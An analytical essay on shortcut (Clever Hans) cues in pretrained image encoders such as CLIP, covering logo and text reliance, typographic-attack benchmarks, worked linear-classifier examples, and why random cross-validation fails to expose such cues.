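BiLRP traced part of CLIP's similarity score for two pictures of garbage trucks to a text logo in the lower left corner of both. The scores of SimCLR and Barlow Twins for the same pair came from the trucks. Earlier work had already found that classifiers trained with labels relied on this logo to recognise garbage trucks.

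To test whether the logo affected accuracy, they pasted a similar one into each of the 400 test pictures, 50 per class. The trucks stayed the same, but the logo no longer gave any information about the class. CLIP's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, a net loss of 18 pictures. SimCLR's fell from 74.8% to 74.5% (one picture) and the supervised network's from 83.8% to 83.2% (two), while Barlow Twins stayed at 80.2%. In more than half of its errors on the altered pictures, CLIP labelled another vehicle as a garbage truck, as one would expect if the logo was responsible.

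Consistent with this result, CLIP's representations of pictures with and without the added logo formed separate clusters on a t-SNE map. The logo did not seem to play a significant role for the other three encoders.

Only the logo changed, so it must have caused the drop. Comparing pictures that already had logos with pictures that didn't would have left open whether the ones with logos were harder in some other way. The result covers only one kind of logo and one set of vehicles.

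The drop is also fairly small, considering that every picture had the logo. Most collections of truck pictures would have it on only some. Even with the logo on every picture, CLIP was about as accurate as Barlow Twins and much more accurate than SimCLR, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have had little reason to avoid CLIP, despite its reliance on the logo. In their supplement, Kauffmann and colleagues describe CLIP as the worst performer on these pictures, but in their table SimCLR is less accurate. (The supplement's text gives CLIP's original accuracy as 86.6%, while both tables give 85.0%.)

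Text can also be a good cue in this task. A police van usually has "police" written on it, and a person could reasonably use that word to identify it. The problem is responding to a tag in the corner that has nothing to do with the vehicle. After the researchers removed the parts of CLIP that responded most to text, its accuracy on the pictures with added logos returned to 85.0%.

### People holding fish

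The experiment used 16 ImageNet fish classes. Anglers often pose with their catch, so people appear most often in the pictures of six classes: barracouta, coho, tench, sturgeon, gar and stingray. When Kauffmann and colleagues compared pictures of people holding coho salmon, BiLRP traced CLIP's similarity scores mainly to the people's faces, and SimCLR's and Barlow Twins' scores mainly to their bodies. The supervised network responded to the fish.

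ImageNet doesn't record whether a picture contains a person, so they used the object detector Faster R-CNN to find out. They kept the test pictures with people and reweighted the classes, so that any class with more than ten such pictures counted as if it had ten. This weakened the link between people and particular kinds of fish. The table gives each classifier's accuracy in per cent, including a figure for pictures without people that appears only in the supplement.

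| Encoder | All fish pictures | With people, reweighted | Without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Supervised ResNet-50 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

Kauffmann and colleagues emphasise the drops in accuracy on pictures with people for Barlow Twins (7.5 points) and SimCLR (3.6 points). But accuracy also fell on pictures without people. CLIP and the supervised network lost more accuracy on these than on pictures with people, and SimCLR lost almost the same amount on both. The supervised network, which supposedly relied on the fish, lost 4.3 points on pictures without people, more than any of the unsupervised encoders.

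Accuracy can be lower on both parts of a test set than on the whole set if the classes are reweighted within each part. Suppose 45 of 50 coho pictures have people in them, but only 5 of 50 goldfish pictures do. A classifier gets 90% right when a picture is typical of its class in this respect and 60% when it isn't, so its accuracy on all the pictures is 87% for both classes. On the pictures with people, it gets 90% for coho and 60% for goldfish, an average of 75% if the two classes count equally. On the pictures without people, the two figures are swapped and the average is again 75%.

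So we would expect a drop on both sides from a classifier that uses people as a cue, but there are other possible explanations. The classifier might respond to something that tends to appear with people, such as a boat, or a fish lying across someone's hands instead of swimming. The untypical pictures might also just be harder. The supervised network's results suggest that an explanation like these accounts for at least part of the drop.

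One way to allow for this is to subtract the supervised network's drop on pictures with people, which was 2.0 points. Barlow Twins then lost an extra 5.5 points, SimCLR 1.6 and CLIP 0.7. The sample is also small. After reweighting, the pictures with people have the weight of at most 160 pictures, and less if some classes have fewer than ten, so the margin of error is probably several points. Barlow Twins stands out from the supervised network, but SimCLR's extra loss could easily be chance. (Both made most of their errors by choosing one of the six classes in which people are common, which is some further evidence that people had an influence.)

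CLIP is unusual because its accuracy fell by only 2.7 points, even though its similarity scores depended on faces, as did its classifier's output for the coho pictures the researchers examined. A cue can dominate a representation, and even influence a classifier, without causing many errors. Perhaps the fish alone would have produced the same answer, and the face strengthened it.

The experiment may also underestimate the problem. Each class is weighted by how many of its pictures contain people, so coho, with ten, counts for more than a class with three. This favours a classifier that guesses one of the classes in which people are common whenever it detects a person. Pasting the same person into every fish picture, as the researchers did with the logo, would have been a better test, although a person is harder to add convincingly than a logo in the corner.

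### What had the supervised network already learned?

In both the truck and the fish experiment, the unsupervised encoders look less reliable than the supervised network, but the comparison is unfair. The supervised network was originally trained on ImageNet with labels for all eight truck classes and all 16 fish classes, which the unsupervised encoders didn't have. It had therefore already learned to separate coho from tench before anyone added a linear classifier.

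The comparison therefore shows that labels for a particular task help with that task, but not that supervised encoders are generally less prone to wrong cues. Testing that would require a network trained only on the labels of other ImageNet classes, so that, like the unsupervised encoders, it had never been taught to tell these trucks or these fish apart. Such a network might well respond to people too.

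Kauffmann and colleagues noticed a related drawback in the supervised network, which matched features that belonged to the same class but didn't separate the parts of an object, such as a truck's wheels and its roof. They suggest that the network was overfitted to the task. Such an encoder could do well on these eight kinds of truck but be less useful for a task that depended on the wheels.

### Do newer encoders still rely on text?

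The CLIP encoder in these experiments dates from 2021, and many developers have since trained encoders on images and text in similar ways. Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that reliance on text persists, although its strength varies widely.

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest of these tests. They took 1,162 photographs of objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, such as a clock next to the handwritten word "taxi", and made a version of each with the word covered up. For 99 encoders, they then checked whether the representation of each photograph was closer to that of the object's name ("clock") or the word on the note ("taxi"). Average accuracy was about 26 percentage points lower when the word was visible.

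The accuracy of the ResNet-50 version of CLIP that Kauffmann and colleagues used fell from 97.8% to 36.6%. The model chose the written word almost two-thirds of the time, while random guessing would have chosen it half the time.

That is a far bigger drop than the 4.5 points in the truck experiment, but the tests differ. In the sticky-note test, the misleading word is one of the two possible answers, and the encoder was trained to match pictures with text. A linear classifier for trucks has no such connection to written words and learns to use a logo only if the logo helps with its training pictures. The sticky-note results measure how strongly text affects a representation, not how large the drop would be for every downstream classifier. The wrong answers in that test are also not Clever Hans effects, but both can come from the same sensitivity to text.

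SigLIP, a later design with a different training objective from CLIP's, was much less affected. The SigLIP encoders trained on the WebLI dataset were 81% to 90% accurate with the word visible, a loss of about 10 to 18 points. Part of the advantage seems to come from the design. When Westerhoff and colleagues compared SigLIP and CLIP encoders trained on the same data, SigLIP averaged 75.8% and CLIP 69.0%, though they compared only two encoders of each type.

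The training data can make an even bigger difference. Ten encoders of one CLIP design, which the same team had trained on different datasets, ranged from 68.4% to 91.8%. The number of parameters was not noticeably related to the size of the drop.

The fault may spread through filtered training data, even when nobody reuses an encoder. An encoder trained on an unfiltered collection of images and captions was 88.7% accurate with the word visible. Another, trained only on the pairs from that collection that one of OpenAI's CLIP models had scored as good matches, was 71.2% accurate. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that the filtering passed on CLIP's weakness. A plausible reason is that CLIP gives high scores to pictures that contain the words of their own captions, so these pictures make up a larger share of the filtered data.

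Some of the encoders that resisted the misleading words may have been too weak to read them, and that kind of resistance is not a reason to recommend an encoder. Thirteen encoders trained on small datasets changed in accuracy by less than two points when the word was visible, but they were only 73% to 91% accurate even when it was covered. The average drop for the other 86 encoders is about 30 points.

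Work from 2026 still describes the problem as unsolved in CLIP-type encoders. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) traces it to particular attention heads, the components of a transformer that control how information moves between parts of an image. A companion paper by the same group, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), reports that turning attention in such heads away from the image patches improved object recognition by up to 46.9% across five versions of CLIP and four sets of pictures with misleading text. Such a gain would not have been possible if those encoders had mostly ignored the text. *Dyslexify* (2025) describes an earlier fix of the same general kind.

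Although SigLIP gets better results, *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, notes that it remains vulnerable to misleading text and that newer robot models such as OpenVLA use it in place of CLIP. There is less evidence about the latest encoders. For example, Westerhoff and colleagues cite SigLIP 2, a successor from 2025, but it is not among the 99 encoders they tested.

They did test systems that combine an image encoder with a language model, and the results show that a weak encoder doesn't settle the matter. All the versions of LLaVA, one such system, used the same OpenAI encoder, which was only 33.9% accurate by itself when the misleading word was visible. An 8-billion-parameter version of LLaVA reached 39.5%, but a 34-billion-parameter version reached 84.9%. The larger version could still identify most of the objects, so the encoder must have kept the information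 it needed. (LLaVA can draw on the encoder's separate outputs for each part of the image, which may preserve details that the single overall representation loses.)

Westerhoff and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA with a different encoder, which by itself was 74.8% accurate in the same test, more than twice the original encoder's score. The new system was still no better than the original at ignoring the misleading words, and it did worse on other benchmarks.

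## How does a classifier inherit a flaw from its representation?

A linear classifier built on a fixed representation in effect measures how similar each new input is to the labelled examples it learned from. If much of that similarity comes from printed text, much of the classifier's output can too. Whether this leads to wrong answers depends on the labelled examples, especially on how many contradict the cue.

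### A prediction as a sum of similarities

For the X-ray experiment, Kauffmann and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Its output for a scan x is ⟨w, Φ(x)⟩ + θ, where w is a list of weights and θ is a constant. A positive output means COVID-19. SVM training always produces weights that are a weighted sum of the training scans' representations, w = Σᵢ αᵢΦ(xᵢ), so the output is also

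f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ⟨Φ(x), Φ(xᵢ)⟩ + θ

Here αᵢ is positive for training scans with COVID-19, negative for those without, and zero for scans on the correct side of the boundary and far from it. A new scan gets a high output if it is similar to COVID-19 scans with large αᵢ. Each term contains a similarity score that BiLRP can explain, so if text accounts for most of the similarities, it can also account for most of the output.

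The truck and fish classifiers were of a different type (linear-softmax), with one list of weights per class. Each training step adds multiples of the training pictures' representations to these weights, so each class score is also a sum of similarities, apart from the effect of the starting values.

Flawed similarities don't always produce a flawed output. A tag that appeared on every training scan would cancel out, because the αᵢ in a standard SVM add up to zero. The tag affects the output only if, after weighting, it is more common or more prominent in one class than in the other.

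Kauffmann and colleagues explain the classifier's false positives roughly as follows. The negative training scans outnumbered the positive ones by ten to one, and most of the negatives came from the NIH and had annotations unlike those on the GitHub scans. A negative GitHub scan therefore doesn't look much like most of the negative training scans, so the classifier is more likely to label it positive.

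The training settings may have made this worse. An SVM's C setting limits the size of each αᵢ. Kauffmann and colleagues set C to a low value, 0.01, and weighted the classes to balance them. If this gave both classes the same total limit, the limit for each negative scan was a tenth of the limit for each positive one. The 168 negative GitHub scans could then have had no more total weight than about 17 COVID-19 scans.

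### A worked example

In the earlier text-stamp example, the classifier relied mostly on whichever of the two features the encoder had amplified, unless the training data separated them. A similar invented example shows how much amplification it takes to cause errors and how many contrary cases it takes to prevent them.

Suppose an artefact and a core feature both have the value +1 in every positive training example and −1 in every negative one. The encoder multiplies the artefact by 3 and leaves the core feature unchanged, so positive examples become (3, 1) and negative ones (−3, −1). The smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side are (0.3, 0.1).

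A positive example with its artefact reversed has the representation (−3, 1). Its score is −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8, so the classifier wrongly labels it negative. The similarity form gives the same result. One training example of each class is enough to define the classifier, with α = 0.05 for the positive one and −0.05 for the negative one. The new example has a similarity of −8 to the positive training example and 8 to the negative one, so its score is 0.05 × (−8) − 0.05 × 8 = −0.8.

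If the encoder had multiplied the artefact by 0.5 instead, the same labelled examples would give weights of (0.4, 0.8). The reversed example would be (−0.5, 1) and would score −0.2 + 0.8 = +0.6, which is correct.

For any scale s, the weights are (s, 1)/(s² + 1) and the reversed example scores (1 − s²)/(1 + s²), so it is misclassified when s is greater than 1. The scale is squared because the artefact's number is larger and training also gives it a larger weight. At s = 3, the artefact supplies 90% of the output for an ordinary example.

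One reversed example of each class in the training data is enough to stop the classifier from using the artefact. If the classifier also has to give at least 1 to (−3, 1) and at most −1 to (3, −1), the smallest weights are (0, 1), so the artefact's weight is zero however much the encoder amplifies it.

A small training set may contain no cases in which the usual link between the cue and the label is reversed. If 2% of cases are reversed, a random sample of 50 has none of them about 36% of the time.

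Strong regularisation, which pushes a classifier hard towards small weights during training, can also make it ignore the reversed examples in its training data. In an SVM, a low C does this by penalising mistakes on individual examples lightly compared with large weights. The table continues the illustration with C = 0.01, a scale of 3, 1,000 ordinary training examples and a varying number of reversed ones, split evenly between the classes.

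| Reversed training examples | Weights (artefact, core) | Score of a new positive example with its artefact reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.30, 0.10) | −0.80 |
| 10 | (0.24, 0.28) | −0.44 |
| 20 | (0.18, 0.46) | −0.08 |
| 30 | (0.12, 0.64) | +0.28 |
| 50 | (0.00, 1.00) | +1.00 |

With 20 reversed examples, the classifier gets 98% of its training data right and every reversed example wrong. With C = 1, two reversed examples would have been enough to reduce the artefact's weight to zero. These thresholds don't carry over to PubMedCLIP, because the effect of C depends on how large the numbers in a representation are. But they show that a few dozen contrary cases in the data can make little difference.

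### Do more data solve the problem?

A linear classifier can learn to offset a representation that amplifies a wrong cue. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) generated data with a core feature that matched the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that matched it no more often than that, then amplified the shortcut by factors such as 32 and 64. With 3,200 training examples, linear models were "relatively unbiased" by the amplification. This makes sense, because training can offset a 64-fold amplification by making the weight 64 times smaller. Amplification matters when several sets of weights fit the data equally well, or when the pressure towards small weights is strong enough to override the data.

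Networks with even one hidden layer of nonlinear units did develop a bias towards the amplified feature, and adding layers made it stronger. With enough amplification, these networks relied more on the shortcut than on the core feature, even when the shortcut predicted the label less well. Someone who puts a small neural network on an encoder, instead of a linear probe, therefore can't rely on the reassuring result for linear models.

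There is also reason to doubt that this result holds for linear probes. In the data that Hermann and colleagues generated, the two features determined all 100 numbers in each input. Real representations also contain many details that are particular to one image. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) simulated such details with random noise. Each input had a core feature that always matched the label, a shortcut that matched it 90% of the time and was ten times larger, and 298 numbers of noise.

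They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 of these inputs. About 100 had a reversed shortcut, which would have been plenty in the worked example. The classifier labeled every training example correctly, but it was right on less than 40% of a test set in which the shortcut was reversed nine times out of ten. On new data, it was right about 90% of the time when the shortcut matched the label and about 30% when it didn't.

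The classifier had memorised the reversed training examples by their noise, which is easy in many dimensions. Adding an example's noise to the classifier's weights raises that example's score in proportion to the number of dimensions, d, but changes the scores of other examples only by amounts of the order of √d, in random directions. The classifier can therefore use the shortcut for most examples and the noise to correct the exceptions, which takes smaller weights than relying on the core feature. Puli and colleagues proved that a linear classifier will depend more on the shortcut than on the core feature when the shortcut is amplified enough and the reversed examples are few compared with the number of dimensions.

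This seems closer to the situation of a developer with a pretrained encoder and a few hundred labelled scans. Reversed cases help only if there are more of them than the classifier can memorise.

Puli and colleagues blame the preference for wide margins and propose training methods that even the margins out. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that margins are only part of the cause. They analysed linear networks trained to minimise squared error on data that form clusters. If the clusters lie at right angles to each other, the average output for a cluster that should score 1 works out as

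πm² / (σ² + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and σ² is the variance within clusters. With m = 1 and σ² = 1, a cluster with 45% of the data scores 0.31 and one with 5% scores 0.05. If the variance is only 0.01, they score 0.98 and 0.83, so the difference between common and rare clusters mostly disappears when the examples in each cluster are nearly identical.

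In this formula, an encoder that triples m has the same effect as nine times as many examples of that cluster. The model is simplified, but Lim and colleagues found similar patterns in a ResNet-18 trained on photographs. They also show that training reduces error faster along directions with larger eigenvalues, which are roughly the directions in which the data vary most. If one direction has nine times the eigenvalue of another, its error shrinks 512-fold while the other's halves. Stopping training early therefore also favours whatever the encoder has amplified.

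### What the trained classifiers used

Kauffmann and colleagues applied LRP to the X-ray classifier's output to see whether it had inherited PubMedCLIP's reliance on text. In each group of scans, annotations contributed strongly to the correct answers the team examined, most of all to the COVID-19 diagnoses. The evidence against COVID-19 also came partly from annotations, but these were consistently in the upper right corner. The LRP results are better evidence of inheritance than the similarity scores because they come from the classifier itself. But the individual maps presented are of correct answers, so they don't directly explain the ten false positives, and maps of those ten scans would be more informative.

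For the truck classifiers, the LRP maps showed that the logo supported the "garbage truck" output only when the encoder was CLIP. The classifiers' errors are consistent with the maps. On the test pictures with an added logo, 55.1% of the errors with CLIP were "garbage truck" predictions, compared with less than 15% for each of the other encoders. If errors were spread at random across the eight equally common classes, 12.5% would be "garbage truck" predictions, so the rates for the other encoders were close to chance.

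A poor classifier makes many mistakes even without relying on a logo, so it matters which class it wrongly predicts. SimCLR's classifier made more errors than CLIP's on these pictures, but only CLIP's were concentrated in one class. The similarity form explains why, since a minivan with a logo is similar to the training pictures of garbage trucks with logos, and those pictures raise its "garbage truck" score.

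The drop in accuracy also seems to understate the logo's influence. CLIP made 78 errors on the altered pictures and wrongly labelled 43 of them as garbage trucks, although it got only 18 fewer pictures right than before the logo was added. It may have already misclassified some of those 43 without the logo. But the logo could also have changed one wrong answer into another, which doesn't affect accuracy, or helped CLIP recognise garbage trucks it had previously missed, which would offset some of the new errors.

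The fish errors are harder to interpret. When SimCLR and Barlow Twins misclassified pictures with people, they chose one of the six classes in which people are most common more than 70% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the supervised network. Random errors would fall in those classes roughly 33% to 40% of the time, so the supervised network's share was also well above chance, even though its LRP maps showed it responding to the fish. Perhaps several of the six species look alike.

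The supervised network is therefore a better baseline than chance, and the difference from it is only about 15 points. After the reweighting described earlier, each classifier's errors count as at most about 25 to 40 pictures, so a 15-point difference could easily be sampling noise. The truck result doesn't have this problem.

### Cues that were never in the labelled data

In the worked example, the classifier learned to use the artefact from its own labelled examples. A classifier can also react to a cue that none of its training examples contained. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) took a network trained on labelled ImageNet pictures and retrained only its last layer on other collections of pictures, which amounts to training a linear probe.

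The original ImageNet network classified pictures as chain-link fences more often when the researchers laid a chain-like pattern over them. They then laid the pattern over test pictures from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, none of them for fences. The retrained classifier's answers shifted heavily towards one class. A network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 wasn't affected, so the sensitivity must have come from the ImageNet network.

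A small change to the worked example shows how this could happen. Suppose the encoder mixes the two features, so that one number in the representation equals the core feature plus three times the artefact. If the artefact is 0 throughout the training data, that number equals the core feature, and a weight of 1 classifies everything correctly. A later positive example with an artefact of −1 scores 1 − 3 = −2, so the classifier wrongly labels it negative.

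More balanced training data will help only if the classifier can subtract the artefact. If a second number in the representation equals the artefact alone, training on examples with the artefact in both classes will give the weights (1, −3), which cancel it exactly. Without such a number, a linear classifier on the frozen representation can't separate the two features, however good its training data are.

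This may explain why balancing the data only partly worked for Salman and colleagues. They added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog pictures, trained a network on them, and then added the square at random to the pictures used for retraining. The classifier was still sensitive to the square when they retrained only the last layer, but not when they retrained the whole network.

Researchers found something similar with faces. They trained a network to tell old faces from young ones on data in which old men outnumbered old women four to one, and young women outnumbered young men by the same ratio. They then retrained the last layer on 10,000 faces split equally among the four groups. The classifier was still more likely to call a man's face old than a woman's.

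Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, also found that models inherit biases from pretraining, but report that fairly minor changes to the fine-tuning data can correct them, often with little effect on performance. Fine-tuning normally adjusts the encoder as well, so this fits with what Salman and colleagues found when they retrained the whole network. The results are less reassuring when the encoder is left frozen.

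### Does one flawed encoder harm many tasks?

Kauffmann and colleagues warn that a flaw in an unsupervised model may cause malfunctions "potentially in all downstream tasks", but the mechanism supports a weaker claim. When an encoder amplifies a cue, the cue becomes easier for every classifier built on that encoder to use, but a classifier will use it only if the cue helps with its own labelled data, or if the encoder has mixed the cue with features the classifier needs. It will then make more errors only if the cue stops matching the labels once the classifier is deployed, and for some tasks the cue is the right feature to use.

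The experiments don't test the strong version of the claim, that one flaw in a shared encoder harms several classifiers built on it. They covered one task for PubMedCLIP and two for each of the other three encoders, and no encoder showed clear damage from the same cue in two tasks. The closest case is text in the images, which affected CLIP when classifying trucks and probably PubMedCLIP when classifying X-rays. But PubMedCLIP is a version of CLIP with further training, so the two classifiers didn't share a single frozen encoder.

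Salman and colleagues provide better evidence that one flaw can affect many tasks. The fence pattern skewed the answers of classifiers for five image collections, which covered everyday objects (CIFAR-10), birds, flowers, food and scenes. A yellow circle, which the ImageNet network associated with tennis balls, did the same for five collections, including one of aircraft. Networks trained from scratch on each of these collections were unaffected.

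But the encoder in those tests had learned from labels, so the tests support the claim about unsupervised encoders only by analogy. The researchers also added the patterns to the test pictures artificially, and few users of a flower classifier will photograph flowers through a chain-link fence. The tests therefore show that the classifiers shared a sensitivity, but not how often it would cause errors in practice. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that most work on this kind of transfer concerns language models, and names the study by Salman and colleagues as the exception in computer vision.

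The claim is most plausible when many tasks use the same kind of data. The logo on the garbage trucks is tied to one class in one collection, so it's unlikely to mislead a classifier of anything else. But a mark that a hospital prints on bedside X-rays would help to predict pneumonia, heart failure and many other conditions in that hospital's data, because all of them are more common in patients who are too ill to go to the X-ray department. An encoder that amplified the mark could mislead many diagnostic classifiers in the same way. Doctors who checked one of these classifiers against another might take agreement as confirmation, even though both were responding to the same mark.

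## Why do cross-validation and held-out tests miss the flaw?

Developers usually test a classifier on examples it wasn't trained on. In k-fold cross-validation, they shuffle the data and divide them into k equal parts, or folds (usually 5 or 10). They train on all but one fold, measure accuracy on the remaining fold, and repeat until each fold has been the test set once. They then average the k scores. A test on a single held-out set has only one round of training and testing.

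Cross-validation and held-out tests both catch overfitting, because a classifier that has only memorised its training examples does badly on examples it hasn't seen. Kauffmann and colleagues say that neither procedure can detect a Clever Hans effect. They report accuracy only on held-out test sets, so their claim about cross-validation depends on reasoning about the procedure and on other people's experiments.

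### Every fold contains the same cue

In the COVID-19 training set, every positive scan came from GitHub and nearly all the negative ones came from the NIH. If we shuffle these scans into five folds, each fold gets about 54 positive scans, 34 negative GitHub scans and 510 NIH scans. A classifier that labels every GitHub scan as COVID-19 is right about 94% of the time in every fold. Cross-validation misses the flaw because shuffling preserves the link between source and diagnosis in each fold.

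Splitting the data by patient, as Kauffmann and colleagues did, prevents a classifier from scoring well by recognising patients from the training data. It doesn't expose this flaw, because scans of new patients from the same hospital have the same printed marks, and the shortcut works on them too.

Developers also use held-out scores to choose between models and settings, and the cue can distort those choices. Delzer and Bender point out that validation data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so a flawed model keeps its high score throughout model selection. Kauffmann and colleagues chose their classifier's low C setting because it did best in hold-out validation. In the earlier worked example, a low C made the classifier ignore the cases that contradicted the cue.

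*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) describes a case in which the ordinary test favours the wrong model. The paper's models predict which of two search algorithms will do better at finding the lowest value of a mathematical function. Both algorithms only compare values to see which is lower, so stretching the scale of the values while keeping their order changes neither the searches nor the correct prediction.

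A model that used all the available features had an R² of 0.85 on ordinary test problems, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. A model restricted to features that stretching can't alter had an R² of 0.45, so anyone choosing by the ordinary test would have picked the first model. On the stretched problems, the first model fell to 0.23 and the second stayed at 0.45.

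### An average can hide a failing group

The COVID-19 classifier's false positive rate was 14% overall, but 0% on the 45 NIH scans and 40% on the 25 GitHub scans. The overall rate is therefore 0.4s if a share s of the negative scans comes from GitHub.

The table shows what happens as that share grows, assuming the rate for each source stays the same and the classifier still recognises 64 of every 70 COVID-19 cases. The last column is for 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have COVID-19.

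| Share of negative scans from GitHub | False positive rate | Class-balanced accuracy | Healthy patients flagged, out of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (as in the training set) | 2.5% | 94.5% | 23 |
| 36% (as in the test set) | 14.3% | 88.6% | 136 |
| 50% | 20.0% | 85.7% | 190 |
| 75% | 30.0% | 80.7% | 285 |
| 100% | 40.0% | 75.7% | 380 |

The classifier is the same in every row. In the last one, it flags 380 healthy people to find about 46 sick ones. (Given the uncertainty in the 40%, the true number could be anywhere from about 220 to 560.)

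The first row is roughly the result that cross-validation within the training set would have given, if the classifiers in each round did as badly on GitHub negatives as the final one. The held-out test set gave a worse result because it contained a much larger share of these scans. That larger share came from how the researchers put the test set together, and a purely random split would have given a result close to 2.5%.

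### The encoder is the same in every fold

When a developer builds a classifier on a frozen pretrained encoder, only the classifier changes between rounds of cross-validation. An encoder that triples the influence of a text stamp does so in every round. The spread of the k scores shows how much the result depends on which labelled scans were used to fit the classifier. It doesn't measure flaws in the encoder, so a narrow spread doesn't show that the whole system is reliable.

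If developers trained the whole network from scratch in each round, a cue that it learned in only some rounds might widen the spread of scores, but this would be a weak hint at best. In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) trained models on heart recordings without a pretrained encoder. The scores still varied little between random folds, although they clearly overestimated performance at hospitals the models had not seen.

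Cross-validating several encoders and picking the best is not enough either. If the cue helps in every fold, an encoder that amplifies it may well score highest. In the truck experiment, CLIP had the highest accuracy on the original test pictures, 1.2 points above the supervised network, but it fell 2.7 points below that network when every picture had a logo.

### Tests that can expose the cue

The alternatives to random splitting all need something that cross-validation doesn't, such as a record of where each scan came from or a guess about what the cue might be.

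| Test | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out a whole source | Source records, and several sources that each include every class | Cues that all the sources share |
| Report the worst subgroup's accuracy | Group labels, and enough cases in each group | Groups that nobody recorded |
| Insert or remove the suspected cue | A suspect, and a way to change it without changing anything else | Cues that nobody suspected |
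| Classify from the irrelevant part alone | A part of the input that can't contain the answer | Cues within the relevant part |

In leave-one-source-out cross-validation, each fold is one hospital or collection, so the test data always come from a source that the classifier wasn't trained on. *The out-of-source error in multi-source cross validation-type procedures* (2016) quotes Geras and Sutton, who in 2013 described arranging the folds by source as a common procedure.

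Leinonen and colleagues compared cross-validation that leaves out whole sources with cross-validation on random folds, using 103,438 electrocardiograms (ECGs) from five sources in China, the United States and Europe. They set one source aside as the "new hospital", used both methods on the other four to estimate performance there, and checked the estimates against the actual result. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Averaged over the diagnoses, random folds overestimated the AUC by 0.04 to 0.11, depending on the type of model. With whole sources left out, the average error was at most 0.03 for every type.

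Individual estimates from leaving out sources were less dependable. For one of the neural networks, their errors had a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with 0.11 for random folds, and there were only five test sources to average over. But when bias and scatter were combined, leaving out sources was still more accurate than random folds for all four types of model.

A drop in score at a new source doesn't prove a Clever Hans effect. The five ECG sources also differed in their patients and in how doctors labelled the recordings, and either difference could lower the score of a model that had learned the right features.

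The test also helps little with the COVID-19 data. Leaving out GitHub removes every positive scan from the training data, and if we leave out the NIH instead, we can test only on negative scans. We would first have to divide the GitHub collection into its original sources. Even then, a pretrained encoder may have been trained on the source we left out of the classifier's training.

Reporting accuracy separately for each group would have exposed the 40% in the worst subgroup. But Delzer and Bender note that group labels are rarely available, and that validation sets often contain too few cases from the smallest groups for developers to choose models reliably.

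Small groups also produce false alarms. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate in each of ten groups, and the test set has 20 cases per group. About 76% of the time, at least one group will score 80% or lower by chance alone. A developer who picks the model with the highest accuracy in its worst group may therefore be picking one that scored well by chance.

**Changing the cue.** Pasting a logo into every truck picture and stretching the scale in the work by Tanaka and colleagues were both tests of this kind. Of the four tests, only this one can tie a drop in performance to a particular cue, provided that the change does not alter the right answer. Tanaka and colleagues could be sure of this because their two algorithms depend only on order. The assumption is safe for a printed letter on an X-ray, but less so for contrast, which may also affect how visible the disease is.

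Removing a cue is hard because the edit can leave a new one. If a developer blanks out the text on every scan that has some, the blank patch marks the same scans as the text did.

One test is to give a classifier only a part of the input that shouldn't contain the answer. If it still does well, the data must contain a shortcut. Raimondi, Passemiers and colleagues (2021), in *Current cancer driver variant predictors learn to recognize driver genes*, used this test on software that looks for the mutations that drive a tumour's growth. In the usual test data, these mutations occur in a few genes, while the other mutations are spread over thousands.

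Researchers built a predictor that ignored the mutation itself and only checked whether its gene contained any known driver mutation. It had an AUC of 98.1, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, which was higher than any of the 11 published tools they tested. They then kept only the genes that contained both driver and non-driver mutations. The gene-only predictor fell to 50.0, and the six tools designed for cancer lost between 8 and 28 points.

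The gene-only predictor had an unfair advantage because it got its list of genes from the same data it was tested on. Raimondi and colleagues recommend putting all the mutations of a gene in the same fold, which would prevent this. But they say the underlying problem is not overfitting, and the usual ways of grouping similar cases into folds don't solve it.

They also acknowledge that some genes are more likely to drive cancer than others. The gene a mutation is in is a reasonable cue for finding suspicious mutations across the whole genome, but it doesn't help decide which mutations within a known cancer gene are dangerous. So this test, too, requires someone to define the task.

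### Diagnosing silence

*All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, September 2026) applied the same test to five collections of clinical speech recordings. Earlier work had reported nearly 100% accuracy in detecting Alzheimer's disease from only the silent parts of another collection, the Pitt corpus.

They used speech-detection software to split each recording into speech and non-speech, then joined the non-speech pieces. They trained the same type of classifier on the joined pieces, on the first second of each recording, and on the full recording, with and without noise reduction. No speaker appeared in both the training and test data.

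One of the audit's three feature sets came from wav2vec 2.0, a pretrained speech encoder, and the other two consisted of hand-designed acoustic measures. The table gives the wav2vec scores as weighted F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

| Collection | What the classifier predicts | Full recording | Silence | Full, denoised | Silence, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
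| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired control of the speech muscles) | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| UCLASS | Where the recording was made | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
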